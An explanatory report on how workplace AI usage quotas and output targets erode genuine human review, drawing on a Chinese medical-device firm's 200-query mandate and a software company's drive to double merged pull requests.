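# How AI usage quotas and adoption mandates affect human review

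## What human review is and how targets reach it

Human review is a step at which a person must examine an output or decision before it takes effect, with the power to change or stop it. For example, programmers read one another's code before it goes into a product, a doctor at a health insurer looks over a recommendation to refuse payment, and a caseworker in a public office can depart from a computer's risk score. The practice is older than artificial intelligence (AI), but it matters more now that AI systems draft much of what people used to write. When organisations are asked what happens if their system gets something wrong, they usually answer that a person checks. The law sometimes requires such a check. The European AI Act, for instance, requires human oversight of high-risk uses (Faas, Kerstan and colleagues, 2025, *Design Considerations for Human Oversight of AI*).

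Over the same few years, some employers began telling staff that they must use AI. Such an instruction is an adoption mandate, whether or not it includes a number. Joshua Brown, who heads security at Spektrum Labs, told IT Brew in *Most companies are requiring employees to use AI* that firms want to know they are getting their money's worth from the licences. Employers may issue a mandate without thinking about review, but the same people have to meet the mandate and review carefully in a fixed number of hours.

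### Nominal and genuine review

In a genuine review, the reviewer can find errors and acts on them. A review is nominal when the organisation records it as done but it could not realistically have changed the outcome. A signature on a form is weak evidence that the signer could have found a mistake. Five conditions distinguish genuine from nominal review: the reviewer has time, information, competence and authority, and faces no penalty for disagreeing.

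A loan officer who reviews a program's recommendations to refuse loans needs enough time to do the check each file requires. She also needs the evidence behind the recommendation, because she cannot tell from a score of 41 and the word "refuse" that the program misread the applicant's income. She has to know lending well enough to recognise a bad refusal, and it helps to know where the program tends to go wrong. She must be able to reverse the decision herself, or at least halt it. Reversing it must not lower her pay or annual rating, or force her to spend an afternoon explaining herself. If any one of these conditions is missing, more of the others will not make up for it. For example, extra time will not help her find an error in the applicant's income if the file lacks the income records.

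Researchers who study oversight have drawn up similar lists. Sterz and colleagues, as summarised by Faas and colleagues, hold that an overseer is effective if and only if they have causal power (the means to intervene), epistemic access (enough knowledge to recognise a risk), self-control (not being exhausted or drunk, for instance) and fitting intentions (wanting to do the job properly). Causal power is close to authority, and epistemic access covers both information and competence. Self-control and intentions are states of the reviewer's mind, which an employer cannot create by giving orders. But the employer does decide how many files reviewers get and what happens to people who object, which is why the list of five includes time and freedom from penalty. Kasneci and Kasneci (2026) give a shorter list in *The Safety Failures We Are Not Instrumenting*, a perspective piece without new data.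 They write that an organisation may keep nominal oversight while its reviewers lack time, evidence or authority.

Of the five, time is the easiest to measure. Faas and colleagues asked participants in design workshops to check an AI system's grading of student tests. Each participant had 20 minutes for two exercises of 41 answers each, or less than 15 seconds an answer. Participants often tried to check every answer anyway, and found this ineffective and frustrating. The workshops were meant to gather ideas for better interfaces, not to measure how many errors people catch. They only illustrate how people who are told to check things tend to start by checking all of them, even when they don't have enough time.

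The two sorts of review can look identical from outside. Epoch AI's *One in five workers delegate work to AI*, a survey of 1,106 employed US adults, found that people used 66 per cent of AI outputs unchanged or with minor edits, and heavily reworked or mostly redid 5 per cent. Acceptance figures don't show how carefully people reviewed the outputs, because someone may accept an output unchanged after reading it closely and finding it fine, or after only glancing at it.

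### Three kinds of pressure

A usage quota is a required amount of AI use, such as a number of queries per month or a share of staff who open the tool each week. Some employers set a number of hours on AI platforms or a number of tokens, the fragments of text by which AI companies measure use, according to a Washington Post report excerpted in Slashdot's *Is Mandating AI Use in the Workplace Backfiring?* (2026). These quotas affect review indirectly. Staff who take them seriously produce more AI-assisted drafts, which somebody has to read. Staff who think them silly may spend part of the day on pointless queries, leaving less time for other work, including checking. The second outcome is probably milder for reviewers, since the answers to those queries don't need checking.

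Usage counts also miss what happens after someone passes a draft on. *The AI Era's Lines of Code?* (2026), a case study of what engineers' token spending measures, describes an anonymous survey with 412 respondents at one company. The company had to ask them separately whether they had handled colleagues' material that they suspected was AI-generated, and how much time it had taken, because token meters don't record that time.

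Throughput targets set a required amount of finished work per person or per period, whatever tools people use. They add to the review backlog when they apply to the people producing the work, and reduce the time spent on each item when they apply to reviewers. AI affects these targets when managers raise them on the grounds that the tools make everyone faster. In a ResumeTemplates survey reported in HRTech Cube's *AI Boosts Output Demands, 3 in 10 Workers Report Higher Load*, 45 per cent of workers said that managers explicitly refer to AI when assigning additional work. The survey comes from a vendor, so the exact figure deserves little weight, but the practice it describes is plausible.

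The most direct pressure is a target for agreeing with the system. An employer might cap the override rate, the share of cases in which reviewers reject the system's recommendation, or mark down reviewers who override often. This removes the fifth condition entirely. Such a target has some justification, because if a system is right more often than the people who check it, many overrides will make decisions worse, and some will reflect favouritism or mood. But a cap limits correct overrides as well as mistaken ones, and the correct ones are the reason for having a reviewer.

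Managers can also create an agreement target without meaning to. Suppose the loan officer must clear 60 files in an eight-hour day. Confirming a refusal takes her seven minutes, while reversing one takes 27 because she has to write up her reasons. Confirming all 60 would take 420 of her 480 minutes. Each reversal adds 20 minutes, so she has time for only three. To finish on schedule, she must agree with the program at least 95 per cent of the time, even though nobody has told her to.

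### How common AI mandates are

AI use at work is now common. Gallup's *Artificial Intelligence* (2026), which uses a random sample, found that 53 per cent of US employees in August 2026 used AI at work at least a few times a year, including 32 per cent who used it at least a few times a week. The U.S. Census Bureau's *About a Third of Workers Who Used AI in the Last Week* (2026) similarly found that about 55 per cent of workers had used AI for at least one of 11 job tasks. These figures don't show how many people are required to use AI, since many use it without being told to.

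Formal mandates appear to be much rarer. In the third quarter of 2026, CNBC and SurveyMonkey (2026) found that 6 per cent of workers were at a company that requires AI, 5 per cent at one that prohibits it, 34 per cent at one where it is optional and 55 per cent at one with no official policy. Founder Reports' *AI in the Workplace Statistics for 2026* (2026) gives the same 6 per cent figure for US workers who say their employer requires AI. CNBC and SurveyMonkey give no sample size with their key findings, and Founder Reports recruited its 2,078 respondents through Prolific, an online service for finding survey participants, so they are not a random sample of the workforce (*AI in the Workplace Report*, 2026). Still, two separate polls agree, and better 2026 evidence is hard to find.

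Some surveys give much higher figures than 6 per cent. IT Brew cites a September 2025 survey by AI Resume Builder in which 58 per cent of 1,295 companies required a certain number of employees to use AI tools. In the ResumeTemplates survey, 60 per cent of workers said that managers expect or require them to use AI. Both surveys come from vendors, which benefit from the publicity that a striking percentage attracts, but differences in what was measured also help explain the gap. The 58 per cent is a share of companies, including any that make AI compulsory for only one department, while the 6 per cent is a share of workers. The 60 per cent includes workers who are expected but not required to use AI; only 21 per cent said it was required. That is still more than three times 6 per cent, and part of the difference may be real, because a manager can insist on AI in a company that has no official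 policy. SHRM's *Navigating AI in the Workplace* (2026), from the human-resources association, reports that 45 per cent of entry-level and early-career workers feel pressure to use AI. Probably a small share of workers are under a formal company rule and a considerably larger share, which no survey has measured precisely, are under informal pressure.

Some well-known companies have tied AI to promotion or performance reviews. Accenture, the consulting firm, has told senior staff that they must show "regular adoption" of AI tools to be promoted, according to Radical Compliance's *The Many Risks of Mandating Employee AI Usage* (2026). IT Brew cites a report that a performance-review platform at Meta would track developers' AI usage and evaluate them on it. A Meta spokesperson replied that the company bases reviews on the impact of the tools, not on usage. Mimecast, a cybersecurity company,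 includes AI in performance reviews but says it gives no credit for amount of use or time saved, according to Stoller's *Why one company won't reward workers for the time AI saves them* (2026).

Mimecast shows how hard it is to mandate AI use without creating a numerical target. Its managers get regular automated reports on each employee's AI use and token efficiency, and staff who don't adopt the "AI-native mindset" would trend towards a rating below expectations. Whatever the official policy, an employee who knows about those reports has a reason to keep their recorded use high.

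Employers have a case for requiring staff to use AI. CUHK Business School describes a field study at a large online education company in China, where an AI tool suggested trial-class teachers for prospective students. *Why business leaders should force employees to use AI*, a co-author's account published by Imperial College London, explains that sales staff had underused the tool. The researchers made its use compulsory for a while to test its performance fairly, and were surprised that people kept using it afterwards. A mandate can therefore get staff past an unhelpful initial reluctance. This finding concerns adoption, and leaves open what happens to checking when the mandate is permanent and comes with a numerical target.

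### Paying for one task out of two

*When Less Is More* (Gong, Hou and colleagues, 2026), a study of one company's usage quota, traces the economics of the problem to a 1975 article by Steven Kerr on the folly of rewarding one thing while hoping for another, and to a 1991 model by Bengt Holmström and Paul Milgrom of workers who have several tasks, only some of which an employer can measure.

A simplified version has one worker who divides T hours between two tasks. She spends x hours on output, which her employer counts, and the remaining T − x on checking, which it doesn't. Each hour of output earns her a bonus b. Checking earns no bonus, but she values it because she takes pride in sound work or fears the blame if an error comes back. That value is v(T − x), and we assume that each further hour of checking adds less to it than the one before. She chooses x to maximise b·x + v(T − x). If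 she does some of both tasks, her best choice is to check until one more hour of checking is worth exactly b to her. A higher b therefore leads her to check less.

Suppose the first hour of checking in a day is worth £40 to her, the second £30, the third £20, the fourth £10 and any beyond that nothing. With a bonus of £15 for each hour of output, she checks for three hours, because the fourth is worth less to her than the bonus. At £25 she checks for two, and at £45 she doesn't check at all. Her conscience and skills are the same in all three cases. A threat works in the same way as a bonus. If a low usage figure can lose her a promotion, each hour she spends elsewhere puts that promotion at greater risk.

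The result depends on several assumptions, all of which sometimes fail in real workplaces. The first is that the worker's hours are fixed. If an AI tool saves time and the employer leaves the target alone, she can produce as much as before and check more. The second is that the two tasks compete. Where faulty items are returned and subtracted from her count, checking helps her meet the target, so the conflict shrinks. The third is that the employer can't observe checking, which stops being true once somebody starts testing for it. The result also depends heavily on v. In a profession with strong norms, or where a mistake has an author's name on it, v may be large enough for checking to survive a sizeable bonus. If v is zero, even a trivial bonus eliminates checking, which is plainly too bleak a forecast for most offices. The model predicts the direction in which a stronger reward changes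 behavior, but not the size of the change.

When an employer cares about two tasks but can measure only one, it may do better with a flat salary or a weak bonus on the measured task than with a strong bonus. The other remedy is to find a way to measure the neglected task.

This argument is closely related to Goodhart's law, named after the British economist Charles Goodhart. In its popular form, the law is that a measure stops being a good measure once people make it a target. Before a quota exists, the number of queries someone sends may be a fair sign of how useful they find the tool. Once a promotion depends on that number, they can raise it by repeating prompts or asking trivial questions, which makes it a weaker sign of useful work. Similarly, the share of items reviewed stops being an informative statistic once someone has to report 100 per cent.

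### Counting the errors that get through

The number of errors that escape review is N × e × (1 − c × d). N is the number of items in a period and e is the error rate, so N × e is the total number of errors, counting one per faulty item. c is the share of items that somebody reviews, and d, the catch rate, is the share of errors in those items that reviewers find and correct. The formula assumes that reviewed and unreviewed items are equally likely to contain an error.

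A hypothetical team produces 1,000 items a week, 5 per cent of them faulty. Its reviewers have 100 hours a week, or six minutes an item. They check every item and catch 80 per cent of the faulty ones, so 10 of the 50 get through. The company then introduces an AI tool and a higher target, and output triples. Management also adds reviewers, but total reviewer hours rise by only half, so the time for each item falls to three minutes.

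| Situation | Items | Reviewer hours | Minutes per reviewed item | c | d | Errors that escape |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Before | 1,000 | 100 | 6 | 100% | 80% | 10 |
| After, if the catch rate held | 3,000 | 150 | 3 | 100% | 80% | 30 |
| After, with a lower catch rate | 3,000 | 150 | 3 | 100% | 30% | 105 |
| After, half the items at the old pace | 3,000 | 150 | 6 | 50% | 80% | 90 |

The drop to 30 per cent is an assumption, and the true figure will vary with the work. However, there is reason to expect a steep drop rather than a gradual one. A reviewer can spot a misspelt name in seconds at either pace, but tracing a figure back to its source might take four minutes. A reviewer who has six minutes can do that, but if she has only three, she can't finish the trace and won't find the error. If most errors are like this, the catch rate collapses while c stays at 100 per cent, and the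 weekly report to management looks the same as it did before the tool arrived.

Reviewing only half the items at the old pace would let 90 errors through, compared with 105 from skimming all of them. Skimming would let fewer through only if it caught more than 40 per cent of errors. A team with some idea of which items are risky could do better still by reviewing those. But it would have to report that half its output went out unread, which is awkward for an organisation that has promised that a person checks everything.

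Automation bias, the tendency to accept a machine's output without enough checking, can lower d even when people have enough time to check. Kasneci and Kasneci cite experiments in which users often accepted incorrect AI recommendations, and in which explanations from the system did not reliably prevent this. They use the term "calibration debt" for a growing gap between how much people rely on a system and how much its performance justifies. Each satisfactory result makes the next check feel less necessary, and serious failures may be too rare to change that feeling. The worker in the two-task model skimps on checking because it doesn't pay, but someone with automation bias may believe they are checking properly, so changing the bonus would not help much.

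People's accounts of their habits are more reassuring. Founder Reports found that 77 per cent of workers review a colleague's work more carefully when they know that AI was involved, and CNBC and SurveyMonkey found that 58 per cent of AI users try to work a problem out themselves before turning to AI. But what people report about their care is a poor guide to d, and neither survey measured whether anyone caught a mistake. Founder Reports also found that 73 per cent of workers at companies that require AI have had to fix or redo a colleague's work that relied too heavily on it, compared with 45 per cent of workers overall. Mandates might produce worse drafts, or they might just produce more AI-assisted drafts for colleagues to run into. The 73 per cent figure also rests on a small group of about 125 people, or 6 per cent of the sample.

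The AI tool may make fewer mistakes than the people it assists, in which case e falls as N rises. This is likely in some kinds of work. In the example, with d at 30 per cent, the error rate would have to drop from 5 per cent to just under 0.5 per cent to bring the number of escaped errors back to 10. If the error rate only halved, about 52 errors would escape each week. Whether that matters depends on what the items are. A company might gladly accept 52 clumsy sentences in return for three times the output, but 52 wrongly refused loans would be more serious.

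Of the four quantities, N and c come straight from the software's logs, but the other two take more work to measure. To learn d, someone has to know where the errors were, either from a second, slower review of a sample or from a seeded test, in which managers plant a known error among real items and see whether the reviewers find it. A manager cannot judge reviewers by the override rate alone, although the logs contain it too, because it does not show how many recommendations were wrong. If reviewers override 1 per cent of recommendations and 5 per cent are wrong, they are catching at most a fifth of the errors. If only 1 per cent are wrong, the same override rate could mean they caught every error.

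## A medical-device company's quota of 200 AI queries a month

Gong and colleagues at the University of Hong Kong studied a usage quota using the text and time of every query that staff sent to one company's AI assistant. Most companies with a quota look only at totals, but with the text the researchers could also see how much of the use was related to work.

The company, which appears under the pseudonym MedTech Corp, makes medical devices in China and has about 9,000 employees and 46 branches. *The Double-Edged Sword of Mandatory AI Adoption* (Gong, Li and Pu, 2026), an earlier note on the same company, describes a large maker of cardiovascular devices with more than 2,000 salespeople and 1,000 engineers. On 1 March 2025 the company opened its AI assistant to everyone outside production. It had built the assistant on language models from DeepSeek, a Chinese AI developer, and adapted them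 to its own technical documents, customer records and regulatory archives. A salesperson could use the assistant to profile a hospital and draft a pitch in about 10 minutes, compared with 40 to 60 minutes for a manual search. By the end of March only 14.8 per cent of staff had sent a query.

On 31 March the chief executive's office ordered all non-production staff, about 5,000 people, to send at least 200 queries a month, or roughly ten every working day. Those who fell short got a formal warning the first time, and those who did so repeatedly were fined 200 yuan, about 2 per cent of average monthly pay. Gong and colleagues add in their earlier note that the warning applied only below 180 queries and that the order asked for "effective" ones. But the counter on staff's screens, which the company also used for enforcement, included repeated and irrelevant queries.

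The share of staff who had ever used the assistant rose to 46 per cent by the end of April and 59.1 per cent by the end of June. About two in five had still never used it, despite the threat of a fine.

### How the padding showed

Gong and colleagues found that 12 per cent of active users' monthly totals at MedTech were exactly 200, and 95 per cent were no higher than 220. The totals should vary widely if people use a tool when their work calls for it. Economists call this kind of clustering at a threshold "bunching". The totals clustered at 200 even though warnings began only below 180, so many staff were either unaware of the leeway or unwilling to rely on it. They also stopped once they reached 200, which a fixed quota allows, unlike a leaderboard of the heaviest users.

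Queries were also oddly concentrated at the end of the month. In a month with 19 working days, steady use would put about 5 per cent of queries on each day. Instead, each day in the first half of the month had about 3 per cent, and each of the last few days had 7 to 8 per cent. Patent examiners also rush before a deadline, but they have to finish real applications, while an employee who was 90 queries short on the 28th could type anything to meet the quota.

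Many employees evidently sent queries just to meet the quota of 200 a month. Of queries sent under it, 31 per cent either repeated one the same person had already sent that month or had nothing to do with work.

That figure depends on how the researchers sorted the queries. They counted a query as repeated only if it matched an earlier one exactly. To judge relevance, they used another language model, DeepSeek-V4 Pro, and gave it each message along with the sender's position, branch and department. They also gave it labelled examples, such as "clearly work-related" for a question about handling a foreign customer's complaint, "generic or weakly work-related" for a question about misaligned spreadsheet columns, and "personal or off-task" for a request for a groom's wedding speech. The model was not given the date or the quota in force, so neither could affect its labels. The researchers then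 classed a query as low quality if it was repeated or off-task, and as high quality otherwise. Generic queries made up only about 3 per cent of the total, so classing them either way would have made little difference.

To test the model, three people independently sorted 1,000 randomly chosen queries into the same categories. The model's agreement with their majority verdict was high, at 0.815 on Cohen's kappa, where 0 is the agreement expected by chance and 1 is perfect agreement. A separate method, which scored how closely each query's wording matched descriptions of the business and the person's job, gave similar results.

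The people and the model all judged each message without the conversation around it, so their agreement doesn't remove this limitation. Someone who types "continue" after each part of a long answer counts as repeating herself under this definition, even if she is hard at work. The researchers reply that repetition clustered near the deadline and fell when the company lowered the quota, even though the tool stayed the same.

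The opposite mistake, counting padding as useful, may be more common. A reworded duplicate does not count as repeated, and a single term from the employee's field, typed without a question, can count as clearly work-related. So some of the 69 per cent counted as useful was probably padding too.

However, staff use workplace chatbots for private purposes even without a quota. Counts, Chen and colleagues (2026) estimated in *AI in the Enterprise* that about 10 per cent of the use of Microsoft's M365 Copilot Chat is personal. They did not count repeated queries, so their figure is only loosely comparable with the 31 per cent, but it would be wrong to blame the quota for all personal use.

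### Halving the quota

After three months, branches told headquarters that staff found 200 queries time-consuming and hard to produce. In July 2025 headquarters lowered the requirement to 100 without first looking at the queries, so it was responding to the complaints rather than to evidence of padding.

The chief executive's office announced the change in a memo instead of a formal notice, and branches disagreed about whether the memo was binding. Of the 42 branches in the main analysis, which excluded four very small ones, 19 switched in July and eight more between August and December, while 15 kept enforcing the 200-query quota until the end of the year. As a result, people doing similar jobs in the same company worked under different quotas for several months, which gave the researchers something close to an experiment.

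Gong and colleagues used a method called difference-in-differences. Suppose staff in one branch send 110 queries each in June and 70 in July, after their quota falls, while staff in a branch that keeps the old quota send 110 and then 100. Queries fell by 40 per person in the first branch, but some of that drop would probably have happened anyway, since they fell by 10 in the second branch with no change in quota. The estimated effect of the lower quota is the difference between the two drops, 30 queries per person. They did this for all 42 branches at once, comparing each employee with their own record in other months and adjusting for whatever affected the whole company in a given month.

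The comparison is fair only if the branches would have followed parallel trends without the quota change. This is less certain than if a lottery had decided which branches switched, because managers who act on a memo at once may differ from managers who wait for written confirmation. The switching branches also started with somewhat heavier use, at 88 queries per person a month against 67. With so few branches, a gap of that size could easily be chance, and the calculation removes constant differences between branches. A branch that was improving for some other reason just as it switched would be a bigger problem. The researchers found no sign of diverging trends before the switch, and neither a branch's size nor its earlier AI use predicted when it would switch.

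| Effect of the lower quota, per person per month | Estimate | 95 per cent interval |
|---|---|---|
| All queries | −28.7 | −42.9 to −16.9 |
| Repeated or off-task queries | −26.0 | −33.1 to −19.0 |
| Non-repeated, work-related queries | −2.7 | −14.2 to +7.5 |
| Sales (sales staff only) | +7% | about +1% to +15% |

Average use fell by 30 per cent, or 29 queries per person a month, and repeated or off-task queries made up about 90 per cent of the fall. The average fell by 29 rather than 100 because many employees sent few queries or none. Users still bunched, now at exactly 100, but a quarter of them went past 110, whereas only 5 per cent had gone past 220 under the old rule. The share of low-quality queries fell from 31 to 18 per cent. Queries with the highest possible relevance score, meaning those about a specific product and a specific customer, problem or set of data, rose by 11.5 per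 person a month.

So most of the queries the company lost by halving its quota were worthless. However, the interval for useful queries includes a fall of 14 a month, which would be a real loss. In one check, which allowed each branch its own trend over time, the estimated fall in useful queries grew to 8.7, and the worthless share of the total fall shrank from about 90 to about 73 per cent.

The average also combines two groups that reacted differently. Employees whose totals had been close to 200 in at least one month cut about 59 queries a month, of which about 20 were non-repeated and work-related. Everyone else sent about 13 fewer low-quality queries and 14 additional useful ones, so their total hardly changed. The 20 work-related queries that the first group gave up may have been helpful work that the higher quota had encouraged, or padding that sounded like work, and it's impossible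 to tell which from their text. Perhaps the second group sent more useful queries because 100 looked attainable to people who had given up on 200. First-time use did rise briefly when branches switched.

### The rise in sales

The researchers could observe individual output only for sales staff, whose monthly sales rose by about 7 per cent after the quota fell. The data cover more than 500 people but only eight branches, so one unusual branch could have distorted the result. Leaving out each branch in turn gave similar estimates. The interval in the table, calculated with a method suited to small numbers of groups, still runs from almost no effect to a very large one.

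Dropping some pointless queries also seems unlikely to raise sales by 7 per cent. Across the sales staff, each extra repeated or off-task query in a month was associated with about 0.025 per cent lower sales. The lower quota removed about 28 such queries per salesperson, which at that rate would add 0.7 per cent to sales, a tenth of the estimate. This is a rough calculation from a correlation, but the gap is wide. Gong and colleagues suggest several ways the lower quota could have raised sales, including by reducing the end-of-month rush to meet it, which might crowd out ordinary sales work, but they say their data cannot separate them. Relief at a lighter rule may also have helped, or the true effect may be near the bottom of the interval. The result is good evidence that the lower quota did not hurt sales, but weaker evidence that it raised them by close to 7 per cent.

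### A push that worked and a number that didn't

The company's managers could fairly say that the mandate increased adoption. In the assistant's first month, 85 per cent of staff did not use it. Within another month, the number of people who had tried it had tripled. Most of their queries appeared to be about work, and work-related use held up when the company halved the quota. By the end of December, 72.7 per cent of staff had used the assistant at least once, according to GameBusiness.jp's *「社内AIを月200回使え、未達は罰金」の結末* (2026), a Japanese trade-press report on the study.

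This defence has limits. All branches received the 200-query order on the same day, so there was no comparison group and, as GameBusiness.jp also notes, nobody can say exactly how much of the rise the order caused. A jump from 14.8 to 46 per cent in one month, right after a threat of fines, is hard to attribute to anything else. But trying a tool once is weak evidence of adoption, and because the company never fully dropped the quota, the study cannot show whether people would have kept using the tool without one.

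The less flattering reading, for which the evidence is also strong, is that staff ran many of the recorded queries just to meet the quota. This is compatible with the first reading, since the mandate got people to open the tool and the quota then led them to add queries to reach the target. A much lower quota might have done almost as much to get people to open the tool, but the researchers don't name a best number. They warn that too low a target may not get people past the initial effort of learning.

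### Consequences for human review

Gong and colleagues did not measure whether staff checked the assistant's answers, and they say they don't know whether staff used the answers at all. The study therefore has no catch rate or error count, and it provides only indirect evidence about review.

It does support the claim that a usage quota takes time from other work. Neither the study nor the earlier note gives the time per query, but if each takes two minutes to think up and send, 200 take six hours and 40 minutes a month. That is only around 4 per cent of working time in an ordinary month, but staff put off much of it until the last few days. Anyone who also has documents to check by the end of the month would lose time just when they need it, and the two-task model suggests that checking, the unmeasured task, would suffer. It is unknown whether this happened at MedTech.

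The study is stronger on how much usage figures can mislead the people who plan review. A manager who saw only the totals would have believed that adoption was high in June and dropped once the quota fell, when useful work with the tool had barely changed. Anyone planning review from the June totals would have overestimated how many AI-assisted drafts needed checking. They might also have assumed that a person who made 200 queries a month knew the tool well enough to recognise its typical mistakes, though an employee who pasted the same question 60 times would have learned very little about them.

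Padding doesn't show that people were careless with the answers they did use. An employee may send 50 junk queries on the last day of the month and still read every serious answer closely. Sorting the queries by quality can't show how carefully people read the answers, and it could mislead in one respect. The study would count a repeated question as low quality, although asking a chatbot the same question twice is a crude but sensible way to check whether its answer holds.

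The sales figures also don't measure accuracy, since a pitch can win an order and still contain a wrong specification. If the lower quota did free some time, sales staff may well have spent it on selling, which the company measured and paid for, rather than on checking. The researchers say later work in research, technical support and administration should measure outcomes such as fewer errors and better documentation. Those are the departments where a wrong answer about a device or a regulation could do the most harm.

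## A software company's order to double its output with AI

A throughput target is harder to inflate than MedTech's quota of queries, because it counts finished work. In June 2025 the chief technology officer of a mid-sized software company set its engineers a goal of using AI to double the number of pull requests each of them merged. A pull request is a proposed change to shared code, and merging it makes the change part of the product. *AI Writes Faster Than Humans Can Review* (He, Agarwal and colleagues, 2026) followed the company from January 2024 to April 2026. Its researchers could also see what happened to human review, which the MedTech researchers could not.

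### Reviewing a pull request

Suppose a programmer has fixed a page that showed customers the wrong total. She submits the fix as a pull request, and she or a software tool picks one or more colleagues to review it. A reviewer reads the changed lines, works out what they are meant to do, looks for mistakes and comments on particular lines. The programmer replies and revises, sometimes over several rounds, until a reviewer accepts the change or someone closes the request. *Level Up! AI-Driven Challenges and Adaptations to Code Review Practices* (Newman, Bird and colleagues, 2026) outlines this process and adds that review has purposes besides finding defects, such as spreading knowledge of the code through the team.

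The software records approvals and comments, but not whether the reviewer read the code. He and colleagues therefore called a human review substantive if it included a comment written by a person, and a silent approval if it didn't.

### How the company doubled its count

The data cover 802 developers and 196,212 pull requests, excluding those opened by automated accounts. Most of the analysis uses the 564 developers who were active in at least three months. Of these, 451 started using AI at some point and 113 never did. Their start dates come from the usage logs of two AI coding tools, Cursor and Claude Code.

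The company reached its target in the tenth month. The average active developer opened 21.2 pull requests a month in early 2025 and 44.3 in April 2026. Merged pull requests per engineer, the measure used in the mandate, rose slightly more, by a factor of 2.3.

Output rose by only about 10 per cent around the date of the order. Most of the increase came when each developer started using AI, and then as they used it more. To estimate these effects, He and colleagues compared each developer's output before and after adoption with that of coworkers in the same months, a version of the difference-in-differences method that the MedTech researchers used.

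In the researchers' preferred comparison, starting to use AI raised a developer's output by about 12 per cent, and the total gain had reached 46 per cent by April 2026. The growth after the initial jump is a correlation, since productive developers also accumulate more use. Two stricter methods put the average effect at only 14 to 18 per cent, and neither estimate was statistically significant at the usual threshold. He and colleagues argue, reasonably, that these methods understate an effect that builds up over time, but the size of the effect remains much less certain than its direction.

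The median pull request grew from 35 to 61 changed lines, and the share with ten lines or fewer fell from 31 to 22 per cent, so developers evidently weren't splitting their work into smaller pieces to meet the target. The average developer was active on 15 days a month instead of 14, which explains at most a fifth of the gain. Some of the extra lines may be padding, because AI tools can write long-winded code, and nobody measured how much the added code accomplished. But reviewers need time to read long-winded code whether or not it accomplishes much.

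### Where the extra pull requests went

The number of pull requests grew by a factor of 3.1, because the company had more active developers and each produced more. The number of people reviewing them grew by a factor of only 1.5, so the load per reviewer doubled, about the same increase that the company's target required of authors.

Human review did not keep up with output. The share of pull requests that at least one person reviewed fell from 89 to 68 per cent, and the share with a substantive review fell from about 39 to about 21 per cent. Silent approvals stayed at around half. Over the same period, the share that an AI tool reviewed rose from about 19 to about 84 per cent, overtaking human review within months of the mandate.

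Falling shares of a growing total are easy to misread, so counts are clearer. For every 100 pull requests the company handled before the mandate, it handled about 310 by the end. Multiplying those totals by the rounded shares gives the rough counts below.

| Human review received | Share before | Share at the end | Number before | Number at the end |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| At least one written comment | 39% | 21% | 39 | 65 |
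| Silent approval only | 50% | 47% | 50 | 146 |
| None | 11% | 32% | 11 | 99 |
| Total | 100% | 100% | 100 | 310 |

Reviewers therefore commented on more pull requests than before. But of the 210 additional pull requests, only about 26 got a written comment from a person. About 96 were approved without comment and 88 got no human review, so the number that went through without human review rose about ninefold.

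The median reviewer wrote comments in about three reviews a month throughout the study, while the number they approved without comment roughly doubled. Reviewers seem to have had capacity for a roughly fixed number of detailed reviews and approved the rest.

Some pull requests went without human review because of a company decision rather than neglect. Late in the study, the company began sending changes through AI review and automatic approval, and other companies have written rules about which changes can skip human review. If this company chose low-risk changes, the loss from skipping human review may be small, but He et al. do not report how risky these changes were.

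The new route also made the company's delays look better than they were. At the worst point in 2025, the slowest tenth of pull requests took more than about 66 hours from first commit to the end of review. That figure fell in early 2026. For pull requests that got a substantive human review, the equivalent figure peaked near 114 hours and was still around 73 in 2026, compared with about 63 before volume rose sharply. The overall figure improved because fewer changes went through these detailed reviews, which were still slow.

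### What a silent approval can mean

Even before the mandate, about half of the company's pull requests got nothing more than a silent approval. A reviewer may approve a change silently because they read it closely and found nothing wrong, because they had already discussed it with the author in a chat or in person, or because an AI tool had already pointed out what they would have said. The last of these must have happened much more often once such tools covered 84 per cent of pull requests.

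Some reviewers also hold back on purpose. Newman and colleagues surveyed 2,590 people at a large software company in July and August 2026, and 38 per cent of those who answered a question on coping strategies said they had become more selective about commenting, leaving out less important issues. 71 per cent said their reviews had shifted towards larger questions such as design and intent. A careful reviewer who still thinks hard about the design but no longer comments on variable names will approve more changes without comment. *These Aren't the Reviews You're Looking For* (2026), a study of AI-generated pull requests in popular open-source projects, similarly warns that maintainers may inspect a change without leaving a traceable comment.

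The opposite mistake is also possible. He and colleagues count a review as substantive if it includes a comment written by a person, so a friendly remark might qualify.

Still, careful silent reading probably doesn't account for the whole increase. Each reviewer had twice as many pull requests (PRs), and the typical one was longer. Unless reviewers spent far more hours on them, or AI summaries made reading much faster, they must have spent less time on each line. At the company that Newman and colleagues studied, 47 per cent of respondents said that, since AI-assisted coding arrived, they more often do a less thorough review than they wanted to, against 19 per cent who said less often. One interviewee said that "lots of people just rubber stamp PRs", and another said of PR authors that "they want an approval, they don't want a review".

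Those accounts come from a different company, and He and colleagues did not measure reading time. They measured the hours between the first human review and the merge, but a pull request can sit untouched for most of that time. Nobody planted known errors, so the share of errors that reviewers caught is unknown. Some of the additional silent approvals were very likely nominal reviews, but there is no way to tell how many from the data.

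### Reverts, fixes and incidents

If reviewers were letting much more bad code through, it should have caused trouble afterwards. He and colleagues looked for two signs of such trouble and found neither.

Reverts, which are pull requests that undo an earlier change, fell slightly as a share of all pull requests across the company, and their share did not rise when a developer started using AI. For each change merged after the mandate, the researchers also checked whether the same developer opened a bug fix in the same code repository within seven days. This was 5.3 percentage points more likely after a change that the company had labelled as AI-written. However, the developer was also 4.8 points more likely to open a pull request for a new feature. Developers who made AI-written changes therefore seem to have been busier in general, and the remaining difference of about half a point or less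 could easily be chance.

This is decent evidence against a sudden collapse in quality, but much weaker evidence that quality held steady. Reverts per developer rose by about 1.4 times, and their share of pull requests fell only because pull requests rose faster. Programmers often repair a faulty change with another change instead of undoing it, which doesn't count as a revert. The test for follow-up fixes would miss a bug that a colleague repaired, or one that a customer discovered three months later. Neither measure covers outages, or code that works today but will be hard to change next year.

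The growth in bug fixes also gives some reason for concern. They rose to 2.6 times their earlier number per developer, the largest increase for any type of pull request, compared with 1.8 times for pull requests overall. Developers may have finally had time for a backlog of old bugs, or they may have been repairing new ones. He and colleagues couldn't tell which because they had no access to the company's issue tracker.

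They also report that AI-labelled changes were no less likely than others to get a human review, and received about 9 per cent more human comments. The comparison is between changes by the same author in the same month, so it wouldn't show a decline between January and April that affected both groups equally. By the end of the study, about 90 per cent of pull requests were AI-written. The result suggests that reviewers didn't check AI code less closely than other code, but it is compatible with the fall in review if they checked all code less.

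Faros' *AI Engineering Report 2026* (2026) gives a much gloomier account. Faros, which sells software for tracking engineering work, used records from 22,000 developers to compare each team's quarters of lowest and highest AI use. In the high-use quarters, teams merged 31 per cent more pull requests without any review, by a person or an AI, and the median time in review was more than five times as long. The number of incidents (failures in live systems) per pull request was 243 per cent higher.

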